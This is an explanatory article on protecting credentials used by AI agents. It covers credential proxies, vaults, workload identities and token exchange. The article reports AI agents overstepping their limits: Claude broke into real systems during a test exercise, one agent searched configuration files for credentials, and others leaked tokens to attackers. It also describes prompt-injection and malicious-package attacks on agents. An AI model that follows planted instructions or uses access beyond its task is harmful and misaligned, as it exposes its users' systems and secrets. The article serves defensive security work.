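# Keeping credentials out of AI agents' execution environments, or minimising and segmenting them

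## What agents run, which credentials they use, and how these are stolen or misused

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web service. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. People use agents to write and test software, sort support tickets, process invoices and run cloud servers. Almost all of that work needs credentials, which are secrets that prove a right of access, such as passwords, API keys (strings that identify a customer to a web service), tokens and signing keys. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them.

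Agents also run code that nobody has reviewed. A coding agent executes scripts seconds after writing them and installs packages published by strangers. If this code runs in the same environment as the credentials, it can read them. Security engineers disagree about how to give an agent the access it needs without giving the same access to everything else running in that environment.

### The parts of an agent system

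Octopus Deploy, a company that sells tools for releasing software, describes a language model as a string function, meaning that it takes in text and returns text. The model needs a harness to open a file or call a web service. The harness is the program that calls the model, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, the harness also handles approvals, logging and recovery after a crash. Commands run in an execution environment, which is a container or virtual machine with its own files, a shell and usually a network connection. Engineers call it a sandbox when it is isolated from the rest of the system. Code hosts, package registries, cloud providers and company databases are services outside the execution environment.

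Suppose a coding agent's model outputs a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them in the execution environment. Two tests fail. The harness adds the error messages to the model's context (the text the model reads before each step), and the model outputs a request to edit one file. When the tests pass, a command in the execution environment pushes the change to the code host, which accepts it because the request carries a valid token.

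These parts don't have to run on separate machines. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started with all of them in one container, according to its *Scaling Managed Agents*. On a developer's laptop, often nothing separates them. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found no counterpart for 65 of them, most of which were protections. The agent has no identity or privilege level of its own, so whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent. Most of these findings rest on documentation and design rather than on tests. In the tests that the team did run, sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions, and when the file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the shell. A rule that keeps one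 tool from opening a key file therefore gives little protection if the agent can open the file through the shell.

### Where the credentials sit

The most common place to keep an agent's credentials is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Many agent frameworks guide developers to store API keys there unencrypted, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). This is convenient because a program can read its own variables without further set-up, but the program also passes them on to every program it starts unless it removes them. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes cloud and model-provider keys that reach every child process because the harness did not remove them. A script that the agent has just written then runs with the same keys as the harness.

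Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested this on a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. With secrets in the environment variables and no protection, all ten runs ended in what Goel counts as unsafe behaviour, which covers access to secrets, unintended use of privileged tools and sending data out. In a separate scenario, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in nine runs out of ten. These results confirm that such failures are easy to produce, but ten runs of a set-up built to exhibit the problem cannot give a rate for newer models or real deployments.

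Developer tools also leave credentials in configuration files in the user's home directory. `~/.ssh` holds SSH keys for logging in to servers, `~/.aws/credentials` holds Amazon cloud keys, and `.npmrc` holds package-publishing tokens. A project's own keys are often in a file named `.env` in the folder where the agent works.

Cloud virtual machines also give programs access to credentials that are not stored on disk. A cloud provider typically runs a metadata service at an internal network address, where a program on the machine can request a token for whatever identity the owner has assigned to the machine. Any process that can reach this address can usually request a token.

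Finally, a credential can end up in the model's context when a user pastes it into the conversation or a command prints it. From there it travels to the model's provider and into logs. *Sandbox Agents* therefore advises developers to treat credentials as runtime configuration and keep them out of prompts, instructions and task files. The test cases in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) include a secret that ended up in the session log after a user typed it to an agent, and an agent that printed its whole environment on request, including a secret. The trade publication SC Media distinguishes keeping credentials out of the model's context from keeping them out of the agent's runtime altogether. A key in an environment variable may stay out of the context as long as nothing prints it, but it is still in the runtime.

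### How an environment turns hostile

Prompt injection is the attack route specific to language models. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. For coding agents, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists these sources of injected instructions: malicious repositories, pull requests (proposed code changes), project histories, the instruction files that coding agents load at startup, and responses from tool servers.

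David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully cure prompt injection. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles a command into a database through a form field. Developers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Attempted defences have so far supported his view. SC Media cites a test by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past twelve proposed defences with a 100% success rate.

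A malicious software package can steal an agent's credentials without manipulating the model. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two poisoned versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, which has about 190,000 downloads a month, on the Python Package Index, the public registry for Python code. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the hidden code ran whenever Python started, whether or not anyone used the toolkit. It collected environment variables with names that suggested secrets, read the environments of up to 300 other processes, and copied `.env` files and the credential files of half a dozen developer tools. It also requested new identity tokens from Microsoft's cloud, though StepSecurity, one of the firms that analysed the code, found no confirmation that the cloud issued any.

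An agent may also choose the malicious package itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes one that ReversingLabs researchers found in an autonomous trading agent, added in a code change that Anthropic's Claude Opus reportedly co-wrote. Attackers also combine direct theft with prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a group of 19 packages that stole tokens directly and also installed a fake tool server on the victim's machine, with injected instructions that directed coding assistants to the SSH and cloud keys.

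A model can also misuse credentials without any attacker involved, by exceeding its task. Mild cases will be familiar to people who use coding agents. Octopus Deploy, for example, describes an agent that searched a system configuration file for credentials because it needed them to finish an upload. A more serious case occurred in Anthropic's security testing, where Claude was given a fictional hacking exercise and wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access. According to the security company Sophos, Claude mistook real systems it found online for part of the exercise and broke into them through weaknesses that included reused credentials.

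These cases differ in who is at fault, but they pose much the same problem for anyone deciding where to put a key, because in each of them something unvetted is acting where the key may be. Designers can't simply forbid the risky part. NVIDIA points out that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, and that a check inside the application can't track a command once it starts another program. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) therefore advises designing agent systems on the assumption that prompt injection and attempts to exfiltrate data will happen. SC Media likens this to the shift in corporate security a decade ago, when defenders stopped expecting to block all malware and began to plan for intruders who were already inside. Malicious packages are already a common problem, but for prompt injection the assumption is still partly a precaution. SC Media concedes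 that the best-known examples are research demonstrations and that no large company has yet suffered a catastrophe from it.

### Theft, misuse and the confused deputy

In a hostile environment, a credential can be used against its owner in two ways, and defences against one can be useless against the other.

Theft means copying a credential and using it elsewhere. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes a package that was advertised as an interface for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and was downloaded more than 29,000 times a week. It worked as advertised, but it also sent its users' login tokens to an attacker's server. These included a refresh token, which can obtain new access without a password and, according to the researcher who found the attack, does not expire. The attacker keeps access until someone revokes the token, even if the victim deletes the package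 and the container and wipes the laptop's disk.

The harm from a stolen credential depends on what it gives access to. *Incident Report* (Durbin, 2024) describes a token, unrelated to AI, that gave administrator access to every repository and organisation Durbin's account could reach, including those of the Python language and its package index. The token was accidentally included in a published container image in March 2023, and the warning came in June 2024. Durbin's review found no sign that anyone had abused it.

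A credential can be misused without being stolen, when an attacker or the model's own error leads the agent to use access that it legitimately has. Microsoft (2026) observed a trial of this on a copy of a large documentation project. The project's bot read each new issue (a bug report or request that anyone may file) and could propose code changes in response. Someone filed an issue containing a comment, hidden from human readers, with instructions meant to make the bot plant malicious code. That person neither had nor needed permission to write to the project.

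A single flaw can let attackers both steal credentials and misuse an agent's access. The security firm GMO Flatt Security found a way for outsiders to feed text to Anthropic's Claude Code workflow for GitHub, the code-hosting service. By default, that workflow could read and write a project's code, so an attacker could steal secrets or have the agent insert malicious code. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, and The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* advises users to update and to remove unnecessary secrets from the environment. Removing secrets limits what an attacker can steal, but the agent still has write access, which it needs for its job.

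Computer scientists called this kind of misuse the confused deputy problem long before there were agents. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate access to do what they lack the access to do themselves. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, took the idea from an incident at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which the user had no permission to change. The file was in the compiler's directory, so the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using.

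*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy attack using a set *R* of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource *s* on a user's behalf and (agent, *s*) is in *R* but (user, *s*) is not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salary, and the agent provides it.

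Prompt injection allows someone who is not a user to give an agent instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise invoices from an inbox. One email contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a second agent that handles finance. The restriction to reading is lost in the handover, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Every identity check correctly succeeds, because the caller is the company's agent, but these checks cannot by themselves show on whose behalf the agent is calling. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) concludes that identity-based defences become ineffective here. That goes a little too far, because a credential that permitted only reading would have stopped the payment.

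Hardy proposed replacing general permissions with capabilities, which are references that both identify one file and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler would not need to use its own authority to write to it. Li and colleagues see prompt injection as the problem that capabilities were invented to solve. David C is less hopeful, because capabilities rely on a program that can keep one party's request apart from another's, and he calls language models "inherently confusable". He thinks designers can make misuse rarer and less damaging but should not expect to eliminate it.

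### An invented example: the repair agent

In this invented example, an organisation keeps its software in 40 repositories, and an agent fixes bugs in one of them. Each fix takes about ten minutes and requires the agent to download packages from a public registry and push a change to the code host. The agent currently has a developer's token that gives access to all 40 repositories for 90 days.

The agent needs access to one repository for ten minutes to make the repair, but a new token covers 40 repositories and lasts 90 days. If one of the downloaded packages is malicious and copies the token, the thief can read and alter all 40 repositories until the token expires or someone notices. If a bug report contains hidden instructions, the agent itself can push a backdoor into any of the 40, without anyone copying the token. That push looks like the agent's normal work to the code host.

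Engineers disagree about what should replace this token. Some, including Anthropic, want to keep credentials out of reach of the agent's code and have a proxy outside the environment add them to outgoing requests. They object that a narrowly scoped token is safe only to the extent that the model can't do harm with it. Others expect code to reach a credential eventually, so they would give the agent its own workload identity and use that to issue a credential that gives access to only one repository and lasts little longer than the repair takes.

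## The case for keeping credentials out of the execution environment

Some engineers want to keep every credential outside the execution environment because code can't copy a secret it can't reach. Anthropic came to the same view after abandoning the shared container it had started with.

### The argument against a shared container

Anthropic runs agents for its customers in a hosted service called Claude Managed Agents. While Claude's code ran in the same container as the credentials, an attacker could steal them without escaping the container. Anthropic explained in April 2026 that a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

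A narrower token would reduce the damage, but Anthropic objects to depending on one because narrow scoping "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". For example, an engineer might give an agent a token that can only create branches in one repository, reasoning that a branch does nothing until a person merges it. That reasoning fails if the company's build system automatically runs the code in new branches and has access to production keys. A weak model might never notice the connection, but a stronger one with the same token might find it while looking for a way to finish its task.

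One of Anthropic's assumptions about Claude had already become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers made the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer finished early, so the resets became useless. That kind of outdated assumption wastes some effort, but one about a token leaves a security hole without producing an error message.

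This is a good argument against relying on scope alone, but it supports moving the token out of the execution environment less directly. An agent that uses a token through a proxy still has the token's access while it runs, and a stronger model can do more with that access too. Moving the token prevents theft, but limiting misuse still requires a narrow scope or some check on each request.

A credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whatever goes wrong there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside, and the separation protects the credential in all three cases. Defences that depend on judgement, by contrast, sometimes fail. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but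 in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Human approval is not a reliable safeguard either, since users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of its permission requests.

An agent that can read credentials can be made to leak them, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt to run in Claude Code, and the colleague ran it. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the file with the user's Amazon cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so they don't give a rate for phishing in general. The instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, so the model's own defences had little basis for flagging it. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have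 stopped the theft, by keeping the key file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

### What Okta's test agents disclosed

Okta, which sells login and identity services, tested what agents do with secrets they can reach. The tests, described in *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and often control through the messaging service Telegram. OpenClaw works with models from different providers and can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can read. Kirk and Daly ran it on several models and tried social engineering as well as direct and indirect prompt injection.

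An agent can disclose credentials without being attacked. Kirk and Daly built a website for an invented pie business and told an agent to fill in the site's inquiry form. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions. The agent entered its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens, in the email address field.

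Models with safety training also disclosed secrets, though under conditions that favoured the attacker. An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to act as a helpdesk administrator, fetched a Wi-Fi password from Apple's Keychain and sent it to an attacker over Telegram. The user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some Keychain items. In a test with Sonnet 4.6, the attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. The agent at first displayed a login token only on the computer's screen, but after a restart cleared its context, it sent the attacker a screenshot showing the token. Another agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account and immediately warned that the user should revoke it.

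Some agents did refuse. One acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context and declined to write code that would expose them. Another became so suspicious that it would not explain how it stored a session token until the researchers pointed out that the method was public.

Kirk and Daly describe individual tests and give no success rates, so readers can't use them to rank models or estimate how often agents disclose secrets. Okta also has a commercial interest, because it sells tools for managing agents' access. Still, the tests show one agent leaking secrets during an ordinary task and another recognising the danger just after causing it. An agent that never held the Gmail token could not have sent it, although someone in control of the Telegram account could still have told the agent to read the mail. Kirk and Daly therefore recommend limiting access and avoiding long-lived tokens,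 as well as storing secrets centrally.

### How Anthropic separated the parts

In the redesigned Managed Agents, the harness runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, sending a command name and input and getting a string back. The session is an append-only log stored outside both. If the container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude and can start a new container. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

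Security was only one reason for this change. In the old design, a container failure destroyed the session, and to find the fault engineers had to open a shell in a container that often held user data. Claude also couldn't begin a session until its container was ready. Anthropic reports that after the change, the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%. The gain came from starting containers only when an agent needs one, so it is little evidence of how much delay a credential proxy adds. But it suggests that a team can separate the parts without making its agents slower overall.

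With the harness outside, the credentials could leave as well. Anthropic keeps them in a vault and uses them mainly for tools that Claude reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside services. Many of these services use OAuth, a system in which a user grants an application a token instead of giving it a password. Suppose that Claude has to post a message in a customer's Slack workspace:

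1. The customer has stored an OAuth token for Slack in the vault and named that vault when creating the session. Anthropic's interface accepts the token but never returns it.
2. Claude requests the tool that posts a message. The request goes to a dedicated proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy looks up the credential that belongs to the address of Slack's MCP server and makes the call with it.
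4. The result goes back to Claude.

Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the OAuth token. If the token expires, Anthropic obtains a new one using a refresh token that also stays in the vault. This hides credentials from agents but does not segment them, since the vault's credentials apply to every thread when several agents work in one session, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*.

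The security company Pluto Security examined the service from inside a sandbox in April 2026. It found that any process there could read one token, which the sandbox uses to identify itself to the proxy for outgoing traffic. The token included the customer's organisation number and the list of hosts that the sandbox could contact. The proxy rejected the token when the researchers tried it from a different container, so this credential would be no use to a thief elsewhere. Pluto Security considers the vault the platform's strongest security property, though its account of how the vault works relies on Anthropic's own description.

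### The unresolved question of the Git token

Anthropic's account is less clear for Git, the version-control program that most coding agents use. According to the April post, Anthropic uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox at the start, then wires the token "into the local git remote" so that the agent can push and pull without handling it. Git saves the remote, which is the address of the repository's shared copy, in a configuration file next to the code. If Anthropic put the token into that address, any program in the sandbox could read the token, which would contradict the post's claim that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox.

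Later descriptions suggest that a proxy now handles Git credentials. In Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), a proxy fetches tokens, including those for GitHub repositories, from a separate vault on demand. *Managed Agents*, a reference file in a third-party software package, appears to be a copy of Anthropic's own instructions for developers. It states more explicitly that the token never enters the container and that a Git proxy adds it after the request has left the sandbox.

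Anthropic's official documentation does not settle whether code in the sandbox can read the GitHub token. *Accessing GitHub* explains that the token is used for both cloning and pushing, that the interface never returns it, and that customers can replace it during a session, but does not address this question. A proxy more likely keeps the token outside the sandbox, but the most explicit statement of this comes from a copy of uncertain origin. Customers can check the Git configuration in a running session and, whatever they find, can use a token that gives access only to the repository they need.

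### One request through a credential proxy

The vault's proxy handles calls to MCP tools. Agents also run ordinary command-line programs, which expect to find a key in an environment variable and send it themselves. A proxy for these programs has to change the requests after they leave the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* documents such a proxy for Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents in isolation on a developer's machine. When an agent opens a pull request with GitHub's command-line program, the request goes through these steps:

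1. **Storage.** The developer has registered a GitHub token on the host, meaning the machine outside the sandbox. Docker saves it in the operating system's keychain, or saves only a command that fetches it when the proxy needs it.
2. **Placeholder.** The program in the sandbox finds a harmless string, such as `proxy-managed`, where the key would normally be. Many programs won't start if they find nothing there.
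3. **Interception.** The program sends an encrypted request to `api.github.com`. A proxy on the host intercepts it.
4. **Host match.** The proxy checks whether the destination belongs to a service for which it has a credential. The list for GitHub contains six domains.
5. **Header overwrite.** The proxy writes the real token into the request's authorization header and discards whatever was there.
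6. **Forwarding.** The proxy sends the request on to GitHub, which receives it as an ordinary authenticated request.
7. **Response.** GitHub's answer returns through the proxy to the program in the sandbox.

HTTPS complicates this interception because it normally prevents anyone between a program and a website from reading or changing a request. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes the usual solution. The operator adds the proxy's certificate authority to those the sandbox trusts, so that programs accept the proxy as though it were the website. The proxy can then decrypt the request, change it and encrypt it again for the real destination.

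If a malicious package sends the contents of every environment variable to its author's server, the author receives `proxy-managed` in place of the credentials. If the package sends an authenticated request to that server, the proxy adds no credential because the host doesn't match. Docker also does not add stored credentials to unencrypted requests, since anyone on the network could read them.

Someone still has to decide which domains may receive each credential. Docker, which configures agents through packages called kits, sets the domains in its own kits and asks users to approve each credential and its domains in other people's kits. An unattended job without that approval starts without the credential. A kit can also declare a credential that only the installation needs. The proxy then stops adding that credential for its domains before the agent starts, unless another credential still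 uses them.

The host side needs protection too. When Docker runs a helper program to get a token, that program runs outside the sandbox. Docker warns users to keep such helpers, and everything they load, out of any folder the sandbox can write to, because code inside the sandbox could otherwise alter a program that handles the real token.

A proxy can't protect a secret left inside the execution environment. Anthropic cautions that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, and Pluto Security confirmed that agents in its tests could see environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt. Anthropic leaves users who aren't programmers with fewer decisions about what to expose. Its desktop product Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access the folder the user picked and Claude's own settings folder, while the credentials stay in the host's keychain.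 The virtual machine could still access an old `.env` file in the chosen folder, along with any credentials in it.

### Other ways to attach a credential

Docker's usual method overwrites a header whenever the host matches. When Anthropic extended its vaults to command-line programs, it used placeholders instead (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). The sandbox gets a placeholder, and the proxy replaces that exact string with the real secret in outgoing requests to permitted hosts. Google's Gemini service for hosted agents also uses a placeholder for GitHub tokens. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid (2026) has the agent set a dummy token so that GitHub's program passes its local check, and a proxy replaces the dummy token in outgoing requests.

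Replacing a placeholder string, unlike overwriting a header, requires deciding where in the request to look. Anthropic lets customers choose headers, the body or both, and describes headers alone as the narrower setting because agents often build the body from the content they are working on. If an agent pasted the placeholder into a comment and posted it to a permitted host, body replacement would turn the placeholder into the real key and publish it. Anthropic enables both locations by default, so customers have to choose the safer setting themselves. Docker offers string replacement for services that don't fit its usual method, but only in headers.

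LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has a proxy that needs no placeholder. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, explains that its rules can match the path of a request as well as the host. A rule might add a GitHub token only to requests whose path starts with `/repos/`. The proxy can also request a credential from a server run by the customer when the agent makes a request. It sends that server the destination, receives the headers to add, and keeps them for a set time. If the server fails or returns something malformed, the proxy blocks the request. Fetching credentials this way lets the customer issue a short-lived token for one user and still keep it out of the sandbox, which combines separation with the narrow credentials that the other school favours.

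Loganathan argues that a human developer may need to see a key to debug a new integration, while an agent usually needs only what the key makes possible. This holds for most routine work, but less well when the agent's task is to set up or repair a login, because the agent then has to work on a part of the system it can't observe.

Unlike these designs, Anthropic's MCP proxy never has code in the sandbox compose the authenticated request. Claude asks for an operation, such as posting a message, and software outside the sandbox carries it out. Claude can do only what the tool offers, and the proxy doesn't have to intercept encrypted traffic. But somebody has to write and maintain a tool for each service. A proxy that edits headers lets existing programs work unchanged, but it accepts any request those programs can make to a permitted host.

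### The repair agent behind a proxy

With a proxy like Docker's, the organisation from the invented example would move its 90-day token to the host and give the repair agent a placeholder. The proxy would add the token to requests only when the agent pushed its change to the code host, since downloads from the public package registry don't need it. According to Docker, GitHub's program works this way in the sandbox without further configuration, so the agent could also open a pull request for someone to review.

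If one of the downloaded packages were malicious and copied every secret it could find, it would get only the placeholder. In the original set-up, the attacker would have had access to 40 repositories for up to 90 days, or up to 3,600 repository-days. With the proxy, the package can reach the same 40 repositories, but only while the repair runs. Ten minutes of access to each repository comes to about 0.28 repository-days, a reduction by a factor of roughly 13,000.

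That figure overstates the proxy's protection, because pushing a backdoor takes seconds. During those ten minutes the package could push its own change to any of the 40 repositories, and the proxy would add the token. The proxy checks which host a request is going to, but not which repository it concerns or whether the agent or the package sent it.

A path rule like LangChain's would help with a Git push, because the address includes the repository's name. It would help less with GitHub's GraphQL interface, where all requests go to the same address and the repository appears in the request body. A token that gives access to only one repository would limit both kinds of request, wherever the organisation stored it.

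### Where header injection fits badly

Adding a secret to a header works when a program would otherwise have sent that secret, unchanged, in an HTTP request. Several common login methods do not send the secret that way.

Anthropic lists signed requests to Amazon's cloud as a case in which its placeholders fail. Instead of sending its secret key, the client sends a signature, *s* = HMAC(*k*, *m*), where *k* derives from the secret, *m* summarises the request, and HMAC is a function whose result nobody can feasibly produce without *k*. Amazon computes the same value and compares the two. A client that has only a placeholder computes the wrong signature, and the proxy can't correct it by swapping strings, because the secret does not appear in the request. A proxy could hold the key and sign the request itself, but it would need to implement each provider's signing method. Anthropic's deployment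 guide offers a more general solution, a custom tool that makes the whole authenticated request from outside the sandbox.

Some programs fail even earlier because they check a key's format at startup. For these programs, Docker lets users set the placeholder to a fake key in the expected format.

Many databases use their own protocol instead of HTTP. The client sends the password, or a value calculated from it, while opening the connection, so there is no header for the proxy to overwrite. Anthropic's solution is again a tool outside the boundary, which runs the agent's queries over a connection the agent can't access. Security then depends partly on that tool. Pluto Security points out that a custom tool in Managed Agents runs in the customer's own application, where the sandbox's protections don't apply, and that an agent influenced by an attacker can send it malicious input. The customer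 has to check that input as carefully as a request from the open internet.

A program logging in to a server over SSH proves that it has a private key by signing a message, without sending the key. Developers often load their keys into an SSH agent, a helper program (unrelated to AI agents) that signs messages for other programs. Docker makes this helper available in the sandbox, so code there can request signatures but can't read or copy the key. However, while the connection is open, any process in the sandbox can request a signature and use it to log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow it to reach. Docker turns this forwarding on by default, although kits in its newest format have to request it. Anthropic avoids the problem for attached repositories by rejecting SSH addresses and requiring HTTPS.

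Some programs accept only a particular certificate for a website (called pinning), so they reject the proxy's substitute even if the rest of the sandbox is set to trust it. Others ignore the environment variables that tell programs to use a proxy. The `fetch` function in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, does so by default. For these programs, Anthropic suggests redirecting the traffic at the network level, and Loganathan gives ignored proxy settings as the reason for building LangChain's proxy into the sandbox's network. Redirection does not help with pinning, because the program still rejects the proxy's certificate. A tool outside the sandbox does help, because it connects to the service directly and its traffic doesn't have to be intercepted.

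A service can send a secret back in its response. For example, an error message might repeat the request's headers, including the token that the proxy just added. Docker searches responses for the custom secrets it inserted and masks them, even if the service has encoded them in one of several common ways. If a response is incomplete or uses an unsupported encoding, the proxy returns an error rather than pass on something it can't check. Docker doesn't promise that this catches every secret. The filter doesn't inspect WebSocket messages (used for continuous two-way connections), and it can miss a secret that the service has split across separate fields.

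A newly issued secret is harder to catch, because the proxy has no stored copy to compare it with. In some login schemes, a program sends a long-lived secret and receives a temporary token for later requests. Anthropic's proxy protects the long-lived secret, but the temporary token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make this exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Docker replaces the returned tokens with placeholders for the OAuth logins it manages, unless a kit's author has turned this off.

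## The case for short-lived, narrow credentials tied to each agent's identity

A proxy can keep an API key out of a sandbox but still let through the temporary token that a service returns in exchange for it. Identity specialists expect some boundary to fail eventually, so they try to limit what anyone who obtains a credential can do with it. Each credential should give access only to what one task needs and expire soon after the task ends. It should also belong to a single agent, so that the owner can see what that agent did and revoke its access without stopping the others.

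### Why broad access is dangerous even if nobody steals it

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent. To avoid delays, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when the agent goes live. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, so the attack goes unnoticed for longer.

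Limiting the agent to reading contracts would have prevented this, but a proxy would not have, because the attacker doesn't need to copy a credential.

Microsoft describes how agents come to have such broad access. A team gives an agent a role that can read everything, because that is quick and the agent only needs to read. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, somebody grants more access than the job requires, and nobody revisits the decision. Modest permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository may look harmless to the people who approve each connection, but it can combine data from all four and act in ways that nobody approved.

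In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, a post on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Artis (2026) criticises fixing permissions before an agent runs. That works for a conventional program, because its developer wrote the logic and knows what the program will do. But an agent given the same task twice may query a database the first time and call a web service the second. Permissions set in advance have to cover every path the agent might take, so they are usually too broad for the one it takes. Artis concludes that organisations should issue credentials when a task starts and limit them to what that task needs.

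Anthropic's objection, that a narrow token depends on a guess about the model, applies even more to a broad token behind a proxy.

Many of the people who make this case have an interest in promoting it. Microsoft, Okta and Amazon's cloud business AWS sell identity services, and Artis wrote the design that the post recommends. None of them measures how much harm narrow credentials prevent. They rely on reasoning and a long history of stolen keys. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identifies static and long-lived tokens as the root cause of many serious incidents.

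### An identity that needs no stored password

Before an agent can receive its own credential, it has to prove which agent it is, and programs usually do that by presenting a credential. If an engineer puts a permanent password in the container so that the agent can request temporary tokens, anyone who steals the password can request them too. Engineers call this the secret zero problem.

A workload identity avoids the problem because the platform identifies the program. The platform that starts a container already has a record of which software it runs, on which machine and under which account. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) defines how to issue identities on that basis, and SPIRE is software that implements it. When a program starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE service on the same machine. The service checks the program's attributes with the operating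 system or the platform and compares them with entries the operator has registered. If they match, the program receives a short-lived signed identity document, such as a certificate with a private key. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents.

Specialists disagree about how long an agent should keep the same identity. In *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing*, Artis (2026) gives each run a new, single-use identity whose name records what program started the agent, what task it serves and which instance of the agent it is. Microsoft prefers a stable identity with a named owner and a written purpose, and puts the time limits on the agent's privileges instead. Artis's method makes it easy to trace an action to one run, while Microsoft's makes it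 easier to keep a list of agents and retire unneeded ones.

An organisation can have both advantages if it records the run separately from the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* distinguishes the agent's identity in the company directory from the service identity it uses to call AWS. Each call also has a transaction identity, which can include session labels, and a user identity if the agent is acting for someone. An investigator can then look up the agent, the run and the person separately.

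A workload identity shows where a request came from, but not whether all the code running there can be trusted. If a malicious package runs inside the agent's container under the same account, the platform will usually treat it as part of the same workload and give it the same identity. The poisoned Microsoft toolkit tried something similar by requesting new identity tokens from the cloud.

### Exchanging an identity for a narrow token

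An identity alone should grant very little access. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Dynamic Ephemeral Credentials* describes the intended order: a workload proves its identity, a policy determines what it may do, and the workload then receives a short-lived credential for that access.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a common way to make this trade, which engineers also know as RFC 8693. Suppose that an employee asks an agent to check an invoice in the company's billing system:

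1. The harness sends two tokens to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The subject token identifies the employee for whom the agent is working, and the actor token identifies the agent.
2. The request names the billing system as the target and asks for permission to read invoices.
3. The server authenticates the harness, validates both tokens and applies the company's policy for the billing system. It may refuse, or grant less than the harness requested.
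4. The server returns a new token and normally states how long it will last. In an example in the standard, the new token is valid for one minute.
5. The agent presents the new token to the billing system.

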